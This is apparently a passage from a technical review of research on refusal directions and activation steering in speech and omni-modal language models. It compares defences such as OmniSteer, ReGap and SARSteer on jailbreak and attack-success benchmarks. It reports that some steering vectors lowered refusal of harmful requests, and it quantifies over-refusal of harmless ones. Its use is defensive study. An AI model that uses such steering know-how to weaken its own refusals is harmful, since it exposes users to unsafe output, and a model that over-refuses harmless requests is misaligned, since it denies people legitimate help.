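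Refusal strength depends on more than how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, because anything that moves both kinds of request along the text vector also changes it. In the table, the video vector retains $0.853 \times 0.896 = 0.76$ of the text signal, yet harmful videos have a refusal strength above 0.9. Unless the two figures come from different layers, harmless videos must also lie some way towards the refusal side, which means the video format itself shifts the activation.

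### What the 80% measures

When Wang and colleagues ran PCA on the seven vectors, the first component explained about 80% of the variance. They conclude that two directions are enough to describe the vectors, one for refusal itself and one for the bias that each type of input adds. But PCA removes the average, so the 80% describes how the vectors differ, not what they share. They themselves interpret this component as an "intensity axis", with the long single-format vectors at one end and the short mixed ones at the other.

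The percentage reveals little about whether the vectors share a common direction, as a simplified version of the data shows. Suppose all four single-format vectors are $(1, 0)$ and all three mixed vectors are $(0.48, 0.36)$. The mixed vectors then have a length of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.8 with the others, near the middle of the reported ranges. Because the seven vectors occupy only two distinct points, the first principal component explains 100% of the variance. It would still explain 100% if the mixed vectors were still identical to each other but perpendicular to the text vector, and so shared no refusal direction with it.

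In this example, the first component combines the loss of strength with the change of direction, because it runs along the line between the two points. That line has direction $(0.52, -0.36)$, which is 35 degrees away from the text vector.

Wang and colleagues use uncentred SVD to extract what they call the golden refusal vector. They assume that each format's vector is the sum of a shared signal and format-specific noise, and take the first singular direction as the shared signal. For the simplified vectors, this direction is only 7 degrees from the text vector and accounts for 94% of the total squared length. If their real vectors are similar, the golden refusal vector is almost the same as the text vector.

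The second principal component separates text and audio from images and video. When Wang and colleagues repeated the PCA on only the four single formats, this contrast became the first component. So even the part of the vectors that depends on the format groups speech with text.

### Steering with the shared vector

Cosine similarity can't show whether the model uses the common direction, so Wang and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at layers 15 to 17. They compared three steering vectors on mixed requests: the text vector, the average of all the formats' vectors, and the SVD vector.

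At the lowest strength, the text vector raised the refusal rate for harmful text-and-audio requests from 83.7% to 95.8%, while the share of harmless ones that the model answered fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%. With the SVD vector, the model refused 97.7% of the harmful requests and answered 96.4% of the harmless ones. This would be expected if the formats share a refusal direction that can be found from text alone.

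The SVD vector's advantage is small. At the highest strength, the model refused practically every harmful request in the three mixed formats with either vector, but it answered only 46.2% of the harmless ones with the SVD vector and 38.8% with the text vector. Wang and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the SVD vector is purer. However, the SVD vector would also cause fewer unnecessary refusals if it were shorter, because the same coefficient would then produce a weaker push. The medium strength allows a fairer comparison, because the model refused 94.5% of the harmful requests with either vector. It answered 82.2% of the harmless requests with the SVD vector and 80.0% with the text vector.

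A fixed push strong enough to stop most harmful requests also blocks many harmless ones. OmniSteer, the method that Wang and colleagues developed from these results, therefore chooses the strength separately for each input. At each steered layer $l$, a small two-layer network, the adapter, reads the activation and outputs a coefficient:

$$h' = h + \alpha_l(h)\,v_{\text{gold}}, \qquad \alpha_l(h) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

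The adapters' training loss increases when a harmful input ends up with too small a component along the golden vector, when a harmless input ends up with too large a one, and when the coefficients are large. The model's own weights don't change. The training data contain about 5,000 examples, including 520 spoken requests.

Across three models and eight test datasets, OmniSteer raised the average share of refused harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2%. A simple reminder to behave responsibly, placed around the user's request, reached 85.2%. Much of OmniSteer's improvement came from images and video, and the results for speech alone are mixed:

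| Model | Harmful speech refused (HarmBench) | Harmful speech refused (BeaverTails) | Harmless speech answered (BeaverTails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 83.5% → 97.5% | 81.7% → 96.7% | 86.0% → 76.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 79.3% → 81.7% | 94.7% → 93.2% | 78.8% → 77.9% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 76.3% → 93.5% | 89.1% → 87.5% | 73.9% → 75.1% |

Only Qwen improved on both speech datasets, but it also refused ten percentage points more of the harmless spoken requests. The effect on general ability was smaller. Accuracy on OmniBench, which tests reasoning over images, audio and text, changed by about two points or less in each model.

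Qwen's refusal rates before steering also support the view that speech and text share one refusal direction. The model refused 81.7% of the harmful BeaverTails requests when they were spoken and 81.6% when they were written. On HarmBench, it refused slightly more spoken requests than written ones. OmniSteer therefore had no gap between speech and text to close, and it made the model more inclined to refuse in general.

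OmniSteer's success shows that the golden vector can trigger refusal in several formats. It doesn't show that the model detects harm along that vector, because each adapter reads the whole activation and can use any feature that distinguishes harmful inputs. Here too, the text vector worked almost as well. When Wang and colleagues used it in OmniSteer instead of the golden vector, the refusal rate for harmful requests spread over text, images and audio fell only from 99.9% to 98.9%.

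### When the modality displaces the activation

Guo and colleagues found a much larger safety problem with speech. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a smaller relative of the model that Wang and colleagues analysed, had an attack success rate of 56.6% on harmful speech. The two studies used different benchmarks and scoring. In Guo and colleagues' scoring, a judge first checks whether the answer shows that the model understood the request. Only understood requests count, so mishearing doesn't lower the attack success rate.

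The definition of the refusal direction also differs. Guo and colleagues ran each model on the harmful requests in AdvBench and subtracted the average activation for the requests it answered from the average for those it refused. Because all the requests are harmful, the difference reflects the model's decision to refuse or answer. But well-trained models answer few of these requests. If a model refused 97% of them, roughly the rate Wang and colleagues found for single formats in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the average for answered requests would be based on only 16 requests.

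To test whether formats share a refusal direction, Guo and colleagues estimated one for each format in Omni-SafetyBench, which presents 972 harmful requests in 24 variants. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair of directions in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B. They report that in all three models the directions are highly similar on average over the last 12 or 16 layers, and even more similar at the final layer.

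Similarity in earlier layers is better evidence for a shared refusal direction than similarity at the final layer. The final layer's activation determines the first word of the answer, and refusals open differently from compliant answers in every format. The directions that separate refusals from compliant answers will therefore be similar at that layer even if the model detected the harm differently in each format.

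So if the direction is shared, why does refusal fail? Guo and colleagues blame what they call modality-induced drift. They took 472 of the requests in all their formats and computed the average displacement $d$ from the text version to the other versions. They then removed the component of $d$ that lies along the refusal direction $r$:

$$g = d - \frac{d \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

For example, if $r = (1, 0)$ and $d = (-1, 3)$, the drift direction is $g = (0, 3)$. Every input then has two coordinates, one along $r$ and one along $g$. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, refused and answered requests fall along the same refusal axis in all formats, but the non-text formats lie further along the drift axis, and images without text lie furthest.

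"Safety Geometry Collapse" is their name for what happens as drift increases: refused and answered requests overlap more and more along $r$. They measure the overlap with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If two refused requests lie at 8 and 9 on the refusal axis and two answered ones at 1 and 2, the average silhouette is 0.86, and the groups are clearly separate. If the refused requests lie at 5 and 6 and the answered ones at 4 and 5, the average drops to −0.08, and a request's position is little help in predicting whether the model will refuse it.

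In all three models, separation fell and attack success rose as drift increased. This pattern may not hold for speech alone, because the analysis pools all the non-text formats. Images tend to have more drift and also have higher attack success rates, so the curve could mostly reflect the difference between images and everything else. A stronger test for speech would compare recordings that differ in drift.

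### Removing the drift

To test whether drift causes unsafe answers, Guo and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it, $h' = h - \lambda g$, at every layer while each model processed the input. Attack success generally fell as $\lambda$ rose, although large values damaged the models' general abilities.

Since $g$ is perpendicular to $r$, subtracting $g$ doesn't directly increase the refusal component at that layer, so any increase must appear in later layers. The change carries forward through the layers and may have a component along a later layer's refusal direction. Alternatively, the later layers may detect the harm from the corrected activation, which Guo and colleagues call self-rectification. The first mechanism would raise the refusal component by about the same amount for all inputs. Guo and colleagues found that the component rose much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones,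 which supports the second.

Their method, ReGap, uses this difference to choose the strength of the correction. It first runs the model with a small correction of $\lambda = 0.1$ and measures how far the activation moves along $r$ at one chosen layer. If this movement exceeds a threshold, ReGap applies a stronger correction, and otherwise a weaker one. For inputs combining audio and text in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, this rule correctly classified 99.2% of both the harmful and the harmless examples.

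That accuracy may partly reflect differences between datasets, because the harmful examples came from Omni-SafetyBench and the harmless ones from another collection. The threshold is also oddly low, at about −7 for audio with text in this model, which means nearly all the harmless inputs moved away from refusal by at least that much. A harmful input could count as recovering even if its refusal component fell, as long as it fell by less than about 7.

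With ReGap, attack success fell in every category that includes audio:

| Model | Speech alone | Audio with text | AudioJailBench | Images (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 56.6% → 8.9% | 48.8% → 25.8% | 49.6% → 17.0% | 82.1% → 17.1% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 57.6% → 14.2% | 35.2% → 16.6% | 45.6% → 9.2% | 86.4% → 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 20.8% → 8.8% | 22.4% → 14.1% | 26.4% → 16.9% | 83.8% → 48.5% |

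The method was not calibrated on AudioJailBench, a set of spoken jailbreak prompts, so those results show some generalisation. Accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, stayed within one point of the original in all three models.

However, the MiniCPM result for audio with text doesn't support the drift explanation. For these inputs, Guo and colleagues list a strong correction of 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, and a weak one of −0.10, which adds drift. Their rule assigned 99% of the harmful inputs to the strong correction, so it should have changed almost none of them. Yet attack success fell by more than half. Either the listed values are wrong or something other than removing drift caused the improvement. The two Qwen models are better evidence for the drift explanation, because their strong correction for audio does subtract drift ($\lambda = 0.20$).

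Guo and colleagues also tried the simplest intervention that the shared view suggests, adding the refusal vector from text. This cut attack success on speech alone from 56.6% to 1.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 57.6% to 11.6% in MiniCPM, and from 20.8% to 2.6% in Qwen3-Omni. The exception was audio with text in MiniCPM, where attack success rose from 35.2% to 50.6%. A direction computed only from written requests can therefore make three models refuse spoken ones, which is more direct evidence for a shared direction than the success of ReGap.

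Accuracy on OmniBench fell sharply, from 32.4% to 15.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 47.8% to 30.4% in MiniCPM, and from 48.8% to 35.6% in Qwen3-Omni. The paper gives the same figures for MMAU, probably because of a copying error, so the damage to audio understanding is unclear. With losses this large, some of the extra refusals may come from the models declining almost everything.

### Partial overlap in vision-language models

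Research on images suggests that drift and refusal partly overlap. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) examined five vision-language models at three layers each. They compared the refusal direction derived from text with the average shift in activations caused by adding a harmless image to the same prompt. The cosine similarity between the two was positive in all 15 cases, with a mean of 0.35 and a range from 0.17 to 0.65.

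Yin and colleagues' cosine of 0.35 compares a refusal vector with the shift caused by adding an image, while the 0.974 for audio compares two refusal vectors, so the two figures are not comparable. A cosine of 0.35 means that about 12% of the image shift's squared length lies along the refusal axis. Yin and colleagues suggest that images push the model partly from refusal towards compliance. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the shift at one layer raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting random vectors of the same size left them at 15.9%.

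Guo and colleagues remove the component along the refusal direction from ReGap's drift direction before they use it, so it can't show whether speech has a similar effect. But ShiftDC, a method they compare with ReGap, corrects that component. It runs the model on both the spoken request and a text version, and cancels the part of the difference that lies along the refusal direction. In Qwen3-Omni, this halved attack success on speech, from 20.8% to 10.4%, and lowered accuracy on MMAU from 77.6% to 71.2%. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, attack success dropped to 1.0%, but MMAU accuracy fell from 66.0% to 3.2%, so the model had largely stopped giving usable answers about audio.

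## The view that speech activations are organised differently

Lin and colleagues tried to steer models with two vectors computed from spoken requests, and both usually made the models less safe. They concluded that speech activations "cannot serve as a feasible operating space for safety steering" and that the refusal signal should come from text instead. Their defence, SARSteer (Safe-Ablated Refusal Steering), does this and works well on some models. But its success is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because if a vector obtained by changing the written part of a prompt makes a model refuse spoken requests, refusal must have something in common across the two kinds of input.

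### Matched pairs of spoken requests

Tests of over-refusal often use obviously harmless questions. To get harder cases, Lin and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one in nearly the same words. For example, "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" They converted both versions to speech with OpenAI's synthesiser. They then gave each recording to the model under test with the same written instruction, asking for detailed steps for the question in the audio.

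The main dataset, Figstep-audio, has 350 pairs on seven forbidden topics. Lin and colleagues computed all their vectors from 100 of these pairs and tested on the other 250. They also built 520 pairs from AdvBench, recorded the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 topics, and sampled 200 clips from AJailBench, a set of spoken jailbreaks, some with distorted sound. Because the vectors come only from Figstep-audio, the other three datasets also test generalisation.

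### Two vectors computed from speech

Both vectors are differences in means, taken at the last position of the prompt in every layer. The harmful-to-safe vector subtracts the average activation for harmful speech from the average for harmless speech. The compliance-to-refusal vector uses only harmful speech and subtracts the average for requests that the model answered from the average for requests that it refused:

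$$v_{\text{h2s}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v_{\text{c2r}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}}$$

Lin and colleagues added one of these vectors, scaled by 0.1, to the model's activations while it generated its answer. The table gives the attack success rates for Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, another speech-language model.

| Model | Vector added | Figstep-audio | SORRY-Bench-audio | AJailBench | AdvBench-audio |
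|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 51.6% | 27.5% | 48.8% | 2.9% |
| | Harmful-to-safe | 84.0% | 75.5% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| | Compliance-to-refusal | 90.8% | 78.4% | 49.0% | 23.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | None | 15.6% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| | Harmful-to-safe | 72.4% | 55.0% | 43.5% | 10.4% |
| | Compliance-to-refusal | 30.7% | 21.6% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The vectors seem to have weakened refusal specifically, although Lin and colleagues call them noisy perturbations. Noise strong enough to have these effects should also damage the models in other ways. On AirBench, a test of general audio conversation scored from 1 to 10, Qwen2-Audio scored 7.43 without steering, 7.32 with the harmful-to-safe vector and 7.44 with the other. Kimi-Audio's score changed by at most 0.01. Lin and colleagues didn't try random vectors of the same length, which would have shown whether any perturbation of that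 size weakens refusal.

### Why separate clusters need not prevent steering

Lin and colleagues explain the failure using t-SNE plots of Qwen2-Audio's activations. Harmful and harmless written requests overlap in the shallow layers and separate in the intermediate layers, whereas spoken requests are already separate in the shallow layers. They argue that steering requires the two groups to overlap so that a vector can move an activation from one to the other, and that speech has "no shared subspace" where this could happen.

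This claim is about harmful and harmless speech, not about speech and text, so it could be true even if the step from harmless to harmful had the same direction in both modalities. t-SNE also doesn't preserve directions. The reasoning seems backwards too, because the difference between two groups' means is easy to estimate when the groups are well separated, and there may be no difference to steer with if they overlap completely.

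Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection in Large Audio Language Models*, interpret such plots in the opposite way. They take separate clusters of harmful and harmless speech as a sign that a model is safe, and mixed clusters as a sign that it is unsafe. When they trained Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, to refuse harmful speech, the clusters moved apart over ten epochs while the attack success rate fell from 56.7% to 7.5%.

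The early separation that Lin and colleagues saw still needs an explanation. They suggest that it occurs because the audio encoder has already processed the speech through 32 layers before the backbone receives it. The harmful and harmless recordings may also differ in something simpler, such as length, which would contaminate the harmful-to-safe vector. A plot comparing two sets of harmless recordings could help rule out such a difference.

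They also support the plots with a number, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $X$ be the activation for a harmful request and the same row of $Y$ the activation for its harmless partner, with the column means subtracted from both matrices. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the harmful requests are arranged among themselves exactly as their partners are. Lin and colleagues measured 0.67 for text and only 0.06 for speech.

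This is a large difference, but CKA can't detect what it was used to measure here. It subtracts the means, which removes the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, and that difference is the harmful-to-safe vector. If every harmful activation were its harmless partner's activation plus one fixed vector, CKA would be 1 no matter how far apart the clusters were, and steering with that vector would be perfect. The low value for speech suggests that the step from harmless to harmful varies more from pair to pair. In that case the average would fit individual requests less well, which is a reason to expect weaker steering from speech, but not steering in the wrong direction.

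A direct comparison would take the cosine between the harmful-to-safe vectors from speech and from text. Wang and colleagues found a corresponding value of 0.974 in Qwen2.5-Omni, though Qwen2-Audio may differ.

### How SARSteer works

SARSteer builds on the observation that written warnings in a prompt make speech-language models refuse more often. It tries to capture that effect in a vector, then remove the part of the vector that would interfere with harmless requests.

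1. Run the model on 100 harmful spoken requests with the usual written instruction. Run it again with "I cannot assist with that." appended to the instruction, and subtract the first average activation from the second at every layer.
2. Run the model on the 100 harmless partners and apply PCA to their activations. Remove from the vector its component in the subspace of the top ten principal components.
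3. Add 0.1 times the remaining vector to the activations at every layer during generation.

Lin and colleagues call the vector from the first step text-derived, but both runs also include the same recordings, whose direct contribution largely cancels. The vector therefore measures what a written refusal changes in a model that is also processing speech. This is weaker evidence for a shared direction than a vector computed from written requests alone would be, but it shows that a change in the text can produce a vector that controls the response to speech. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that directions computed only from text also work on images, and that subtracting the average effect of an image helped to separate harmful images from harmless ones.

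The second step is supposed to make the vector selective. Suppose that near an activation $h$ the model's tendency to refuse is roughly $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$. Steering with the corrected vector $v_\perp$ then changes it by

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha \, w \cdot v_\perp$$

All inputs receive the same $v_\perp$, so any selectivity must come from the local gradient $w$, which differs between inputs. Lin and colleagues assume that for ordinary harmless requests $w$ lies inside the PCA subspace, so its product with $v_\perp$ is zero. PCA doesn't guarantee this, because $w$ need not lie along the directions with the most variance.

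### Results and the balanced refusal rate

A defence can lower attack success simply by refusing more of everything. Lin and colleagues therefore combine the refusal rates on harmful requests and on their harmless partners into a balanced refusal rate:

$$\mathrm{BRR} = \frac{1 + RR_{\text{harmful}} - RR_{\text{harmless}}}{2}$$

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones scores 85%. A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 50%.

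They compared SARSteer with AdaShield and FSD, two defences from vision-language models that add written safety instructions to the prompt. The first three results columns show attack success rates (lower is better), and the last two show balanced refusal rates (higher is better).

| Model | Defence | Figstep-audio | SORRY-Bench-audio | AJailBench | BRR, Figstep-audio | BRR, AdvBench-audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
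| Qwen2-Audio | None | 51.6% | 27.5% | 48.8% | 70.2% | 85.2% |
| | AdaShield | 30.0% | 20.5% | 19.0% | 69.8% | 79.8% |
| | FSD | 12.0% | 10.6% | 19.0% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| | SARSteer | 10.8% | 13.4% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | None | 15.6% | 12.5% | 17.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| | AdaShield | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 52.6% | 45.3% |
| | FSD | 19.6% | 11.1% | 12.5% | 61.2% | 54.8% |
| | SARSteer | 10.0% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 88.8% | 86.8% |

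FSD raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate on harmful Figstep requests from 62.0% to 90.0%, but it also raised the refusal rate on the paired harmless requests from 21.6% to 63.6%. Ordinary tests don't reveal this second increase. With FSD, the model refused less than 3% of AirBench questions, which are nowhere near borderline.

SARSteer did much better than FSD here, but it probably still made Qwen2-Audio refuse more harmless requests than it did without any defence. Its balanced rate implies that the model refused harmful requests about 60 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The attack failed on 89.2% of harmful requests. If the model refused at least those, it also refused at least 29% of the harmless ones.

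These figures are only approximate because refusal and attack success were judged by different methods. Undefended Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful Figstep requests and answered 51.6% of them harmfully. The total exceeds 100%, so at least 13.6% of its answers counted as both refusals and successful attacks. A phrase search identified refusals by wording such as "avoid" and "it's important to note", which a compliant answer can also contain. A language model judged attack success. When people checked 500 answers, they found that 43 of the 226 it had labelled unsafe were refusals followed by related but harmless advice.

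Kimi-Audio's gain in balanced refusal rate is larger and hard to explain. With no defence, its attack success on AdvBench-audio was zero. If it refused nearly all the harmful requests, its balanced rate of 60.8% implies that it also refused about 78% of the harmless ones. With SARSteer it can't have refused more than 27%. So adding a refusal vector made the model refuse far fewer harmless requests, although the argument for removing the PCA component implies only that such refusals shouldn't increase. The two failed vectors also raised the balanced rate to over 80%. Perhaps many different small changes to the activations would reduce Kimi-Audio's over-refusal, so random vectors would have been a useful control here too.

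The result is stable on Qwen2-Audio, where attack success on Figstep stayed between 10.8% and 12.4% over five random seeds. SARSteer also worked against rephrased jailbreaks read aloud, reducing attack success on 50 such requests from 58% to 10% in Kimi-Audio.

### What the components contribute

The vector from the first step accounts for most of the safety gain. Without the PCA correction, attack success was similar but the balanced refusal rate was lower, so the correction mainly protects harmless requests. Results hardly changed when Lin and colleagues used 10 requests instead of 100, or varied the number of principal components between 5 and 45, but changing the steering coefficient had a much larger effect.

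To show that PCA is needed, they compared it with a simpler correction based on the average harmless activation $\bar{h}$. They subtracted the projection of $\bar{h}$ onto the refusal vector $\hat{v}$:

$$\hat{v}' = \hat{v} - \frac{\bar{h} \cdot \hat{v}}{\|\hat{v}\|^2}\,\hat{v}$$

This version blocked fewer attacks, but the comparison isn't fair. The subtracted term is a multiple of $\hat{v}$, so the formula can only stretch, shrink or reverse the vector. With $\hat{v} = (2, 0)$ and $\bar{h} = (3, 5)$, the result is $(-1, 0)$, which points away from refusal. A fair comparison would remove from $\hat{v}$ its component along $\bar{h}$.

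SVD comes closer to that comparison, because without centring it can also capture the average harmless activation. On Qwen2-Audio it performed about as well as PCA:

| Method | Attack success, Figstep-audio | Attack success, SORRY-Bench-audio | BRR, Figstep-audio | AirBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 27.5% | 70.2% | 7.43 |
| PCA | 10.8% | 13.4% | 80.0% | 7.53 |
| SVD | 12.4% | 12.3% | 81.2% | 8.33 |
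| Kernel PCA | 2.0% | 1.1% | 50.8% | 5.27 |

Kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, had the lowest attack success only because the model produced gibberish. Lin and colleagues take this as support for linear methods. But the gibberish could equally result from how they converted the nonlinear components back into a vector, since kernel PCA finds its components in a different space from the activations.

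Two further tests by Lin and colleagues help show what the vector represents. First, they computed it from harmless spoken requests with and without the appended refusal. Attack success on Figstep still fell from 51.6% to 27.6% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 6.8% in Kimi-Audio. The vector therefore works even when computed without harmful content, and it seems to represent refusal more than harmfulness. Second, they varied the refusal text. In Kimi-Audio, a long instruction borrowed from AdaShield cut attack success to 1.2%, but a list of four sample refusals left it at 16.4%, slightly worse than no defence.

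Finally, they measured the dot product of the corrected vector with the activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. The averages were −552 and −651, so harmful speech lay further towards refusal along a vector derived from a written sentence. This suggests that speech and text share some structure, although the harmful values vary so widely (standard deviation 292) that a few outliers could account for much of the difference. The result doesn't confirm that the steering is selective, because that depends on $w \cdot v_\perp$, not $h \cdot v_\perp$. The harmless average is also about ten times as large in magnitude as the spread of the harmless values (63), so PCA left a large component shared by the harmless requests.

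### The sign of the harmful-to-safe vector

The harmful-to-safe vector may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that it pointed the wrong way. It runs from harmful to harmless. Arditi and colleagues, whom Lin and colleagues cite for this kind of contrast, made text models refuse by adding the opposite direction. The coefficient was +0.1, the same as for SARSteer, so it did not reverse the vector.

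A "safe" request is one that the model answers, so moving the activation for a harmful request towards those for harmless requests should make the model treat it as harmless and answer it. In text models, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) associates negative coefficients on a refusal direction with compliance. If speech and text activations were organised alike, attack success should therefore rise.

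This is an inference from the published formulas, and the code might differ from them. Results on three newer speech-language models fit the inference well. The harmful refusal rates in this table follow from the balanced rates and harmless refusal rates that Lin and colleagues report for Figstep-audio.

| Model | Measure | No vector | Harmful-to-safe | Compliance-to-refusal | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
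| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Attack success | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| | Harmful requests refused | 43.6% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Attack success | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| | Harmful requests refused | 91.6% | 31.2% | 48.8% | 89.6% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | Attack success | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |
| | Harmful requests refused | 43.2% | 30.8% | 36.0% | 39.2% |

The harmful-to-safe vector reduced refusals in all three models, almost to zero in Qwen2.5-Omni. By the same reasoning as for SARSteer, Kimi-Audio also refused fewer harmless requests with it. However, in the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which has had no instruction tuning, the vector instead lowered attack success on Figstep from 62.8% to 45.6%. But that model refused harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, so there was little refusal for the vector to remove.

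The compliance-to-refusal vector reduced refusals in all three newer models. As published, it points from answered to refused requests and should have increased them, so its sign doesn't explain the failure. Too few examples could be the reason in Qwen3-Omni, which answers so few harmful requests that the "answered" average may rest on about eight of them. That can't be the reason in Qwen2-Audio, which refused only 62% of harmful requests and so left many more answered examples. The two groups may also differ in topic, or the phrase search may have put compliant answers in the refused group, but either problem should weaken the vector's effect, not reverse it. This failure is the best evidence Lin and colleagues have that speech activations are organised differently, especially since Guo and colleagues used the same contrast on written requests and got a vector that made models refuse spoken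 ones.

Repeating both experiments with a coefficient of −0.1 would be an easy way to learn more. If the harmful-to-safe vector then increased refusal, speech activations would already provide a usable refusal direction. If both vectors increased refusal, the problem would probably be in the implementation.

SARSteer itself is less effective on these models. It helped in Qwen2.5-Omni, made little difference in Qwen3-Omni, and lowered attack success in Voxtral less than the supposedly unusable compliance-to-refusal vector did. Neither vector increased Voxtral's refusals, so the drop in attack success must have come from answers that were harmless for some other reason.

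### Training and steering on speech activations

Yang and colleagues used speech activations to make models safer, but they trained the models instead of adding a vector at run time. Their 700 harmful spoken questions came from 14 categories of BeaverTails, a text safety dataset. GPT-4-Turbo changed one to three words in each question to make a harmless version. For example, "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" became a question about teaching the dog to befriend them.

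At the last layer, they averaged the activations for harmful speech accompanied by a written request to refuse, and subtracted the average for harmless speech with an ordinary instruction. This difference is the sum of two familiar parts:

$$\Delta = \big(\bar{h}_{\text{harmful + refusal text}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}\big) + \big(\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

The first part is the same kind of vector as SARSteer's, and the second is the harmful-to-safe vector with its sign reversed. Yang and colleagues kept only the coordinates that most increase the logit of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. They then fine-tuned the backbone so that harmful speech would produce its original activation plus this vector, and harmless speech would produce its original activation minus the vector. A penalty on weight changes limited the damage to other abilities.

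| Model | Attack success, speech with text | Attack success, text only | Attack success, speech only | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 56.7% → 7.5% | 19.5% → 0.5% | Not supported | 1.1% → 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 28.1% → 5.9% | 10.9% → 2.8% | 6.2% → 2.4% | 1.3% → 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.0% → 2.1% | 13.1% → 2.7% | 8.6% → 1.7% | 1.7% → 2.2% |

Every training example contained speech, yet the models also became safer on purely written requests. This would be surprising if the backbone handled speech and text in unrelated ways. Over-refusal rose only slightly, so the trained models could also tell harmful speech from harmless speech. But training can create new structure, so the original models may have been organised differently. The results also do not show how much the speech contrast contributed, since the written refusal request alone might have been enough.

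When Lin and colleagues repeated this training on Qwen2-Audio with 100 Figstep samples, attack success on Figstep was 52.4%, no better than without a defence. The original training set had 1,400 questions, so the comparison mostly shows that SARSteer needs less data.

Steering can also work on speech activations without any training. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for tasks such as transcription in Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. They gave the models the same recordings with instructions to transcribe and with instructions to do something else, then took the difference between the two sets of average activations. When Qwen2-Audio received recordings with no instruction, adding the transcription vector at one layer reduced the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, from 239.9% to 8.4%. (The rate can exceed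 100% because the model can add words that nobody said.) A random vector of the same length reduced it only to 196.7%.

Baroudi and colleagues got a word error rate of 8.4% when they added a steering vector at every position and 14.9% when they added it only at text positions, although they had worried that steering the audio positions would blur the speech. This result is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' general claim that speech activations can't be steered, because they based that claim partly on the same model. It also suggests that vectors computed from speech might work better if they were applied to the prompt as well as the generated answer.

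Baroudi and colleagues obtained one useful vector without any audio. They asked each model to translate 30 written English sentences and computed a direction for writing in the target language's script. Adding this direction while Phi-4-Multimodal transcribed Russian speech lowered the character error rate from 91.4% to 62.2%, although the rate for Arabic rose slightly.

Like SARSteer, the transcription vector depends on a contrast between written instructions, so it doesn't show that a contrast between recordings can work. The closest precedent for that is a method that Baroudi and colleagues cite, which compares recordings of the same words in different accents and uses the resulting directions to improve transcription. However, harm usually isn't audible in the way that accent is.

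## The view that sharing depends on how audio is joined to the text model

Most of the evidence for a shared refusal direction comes from Qwen2.5-Omni and other omni-modal models, while most of the evidence against it comes from Qwen2-Audio. Both sides could be right about the models they studied. On the third view, whether speech and text share a refusal direction varies by model, because the encoder, the projector and the training on audio together determine where a spoken request lands in the backbone's activation space. The refusal direction from text training applies to spoken requests that land where text requests do, but the model may have to learn to refuse others separately. If this view is right, developers can't assume that a safety vector that works in one model will work in another.

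### Fine-tuning on speech and on transcripts

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) argue for this view in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They fine-tuned three speech-language models on harmless spoken questions and found that the models often refused fewer harmful spoken requests afterwards. For Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, they repeated the training with written transcripts of the same questions. They tested all the models on speech, so the experiment shows whether the effects of training on text carry over to spoken requests.

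Both models have a Qwen2.5-7B backbone with 28 layers, numbered here from 0 to 27. Roh and colleagues kept the audio encoder frozen and adapted the backbone with LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights.

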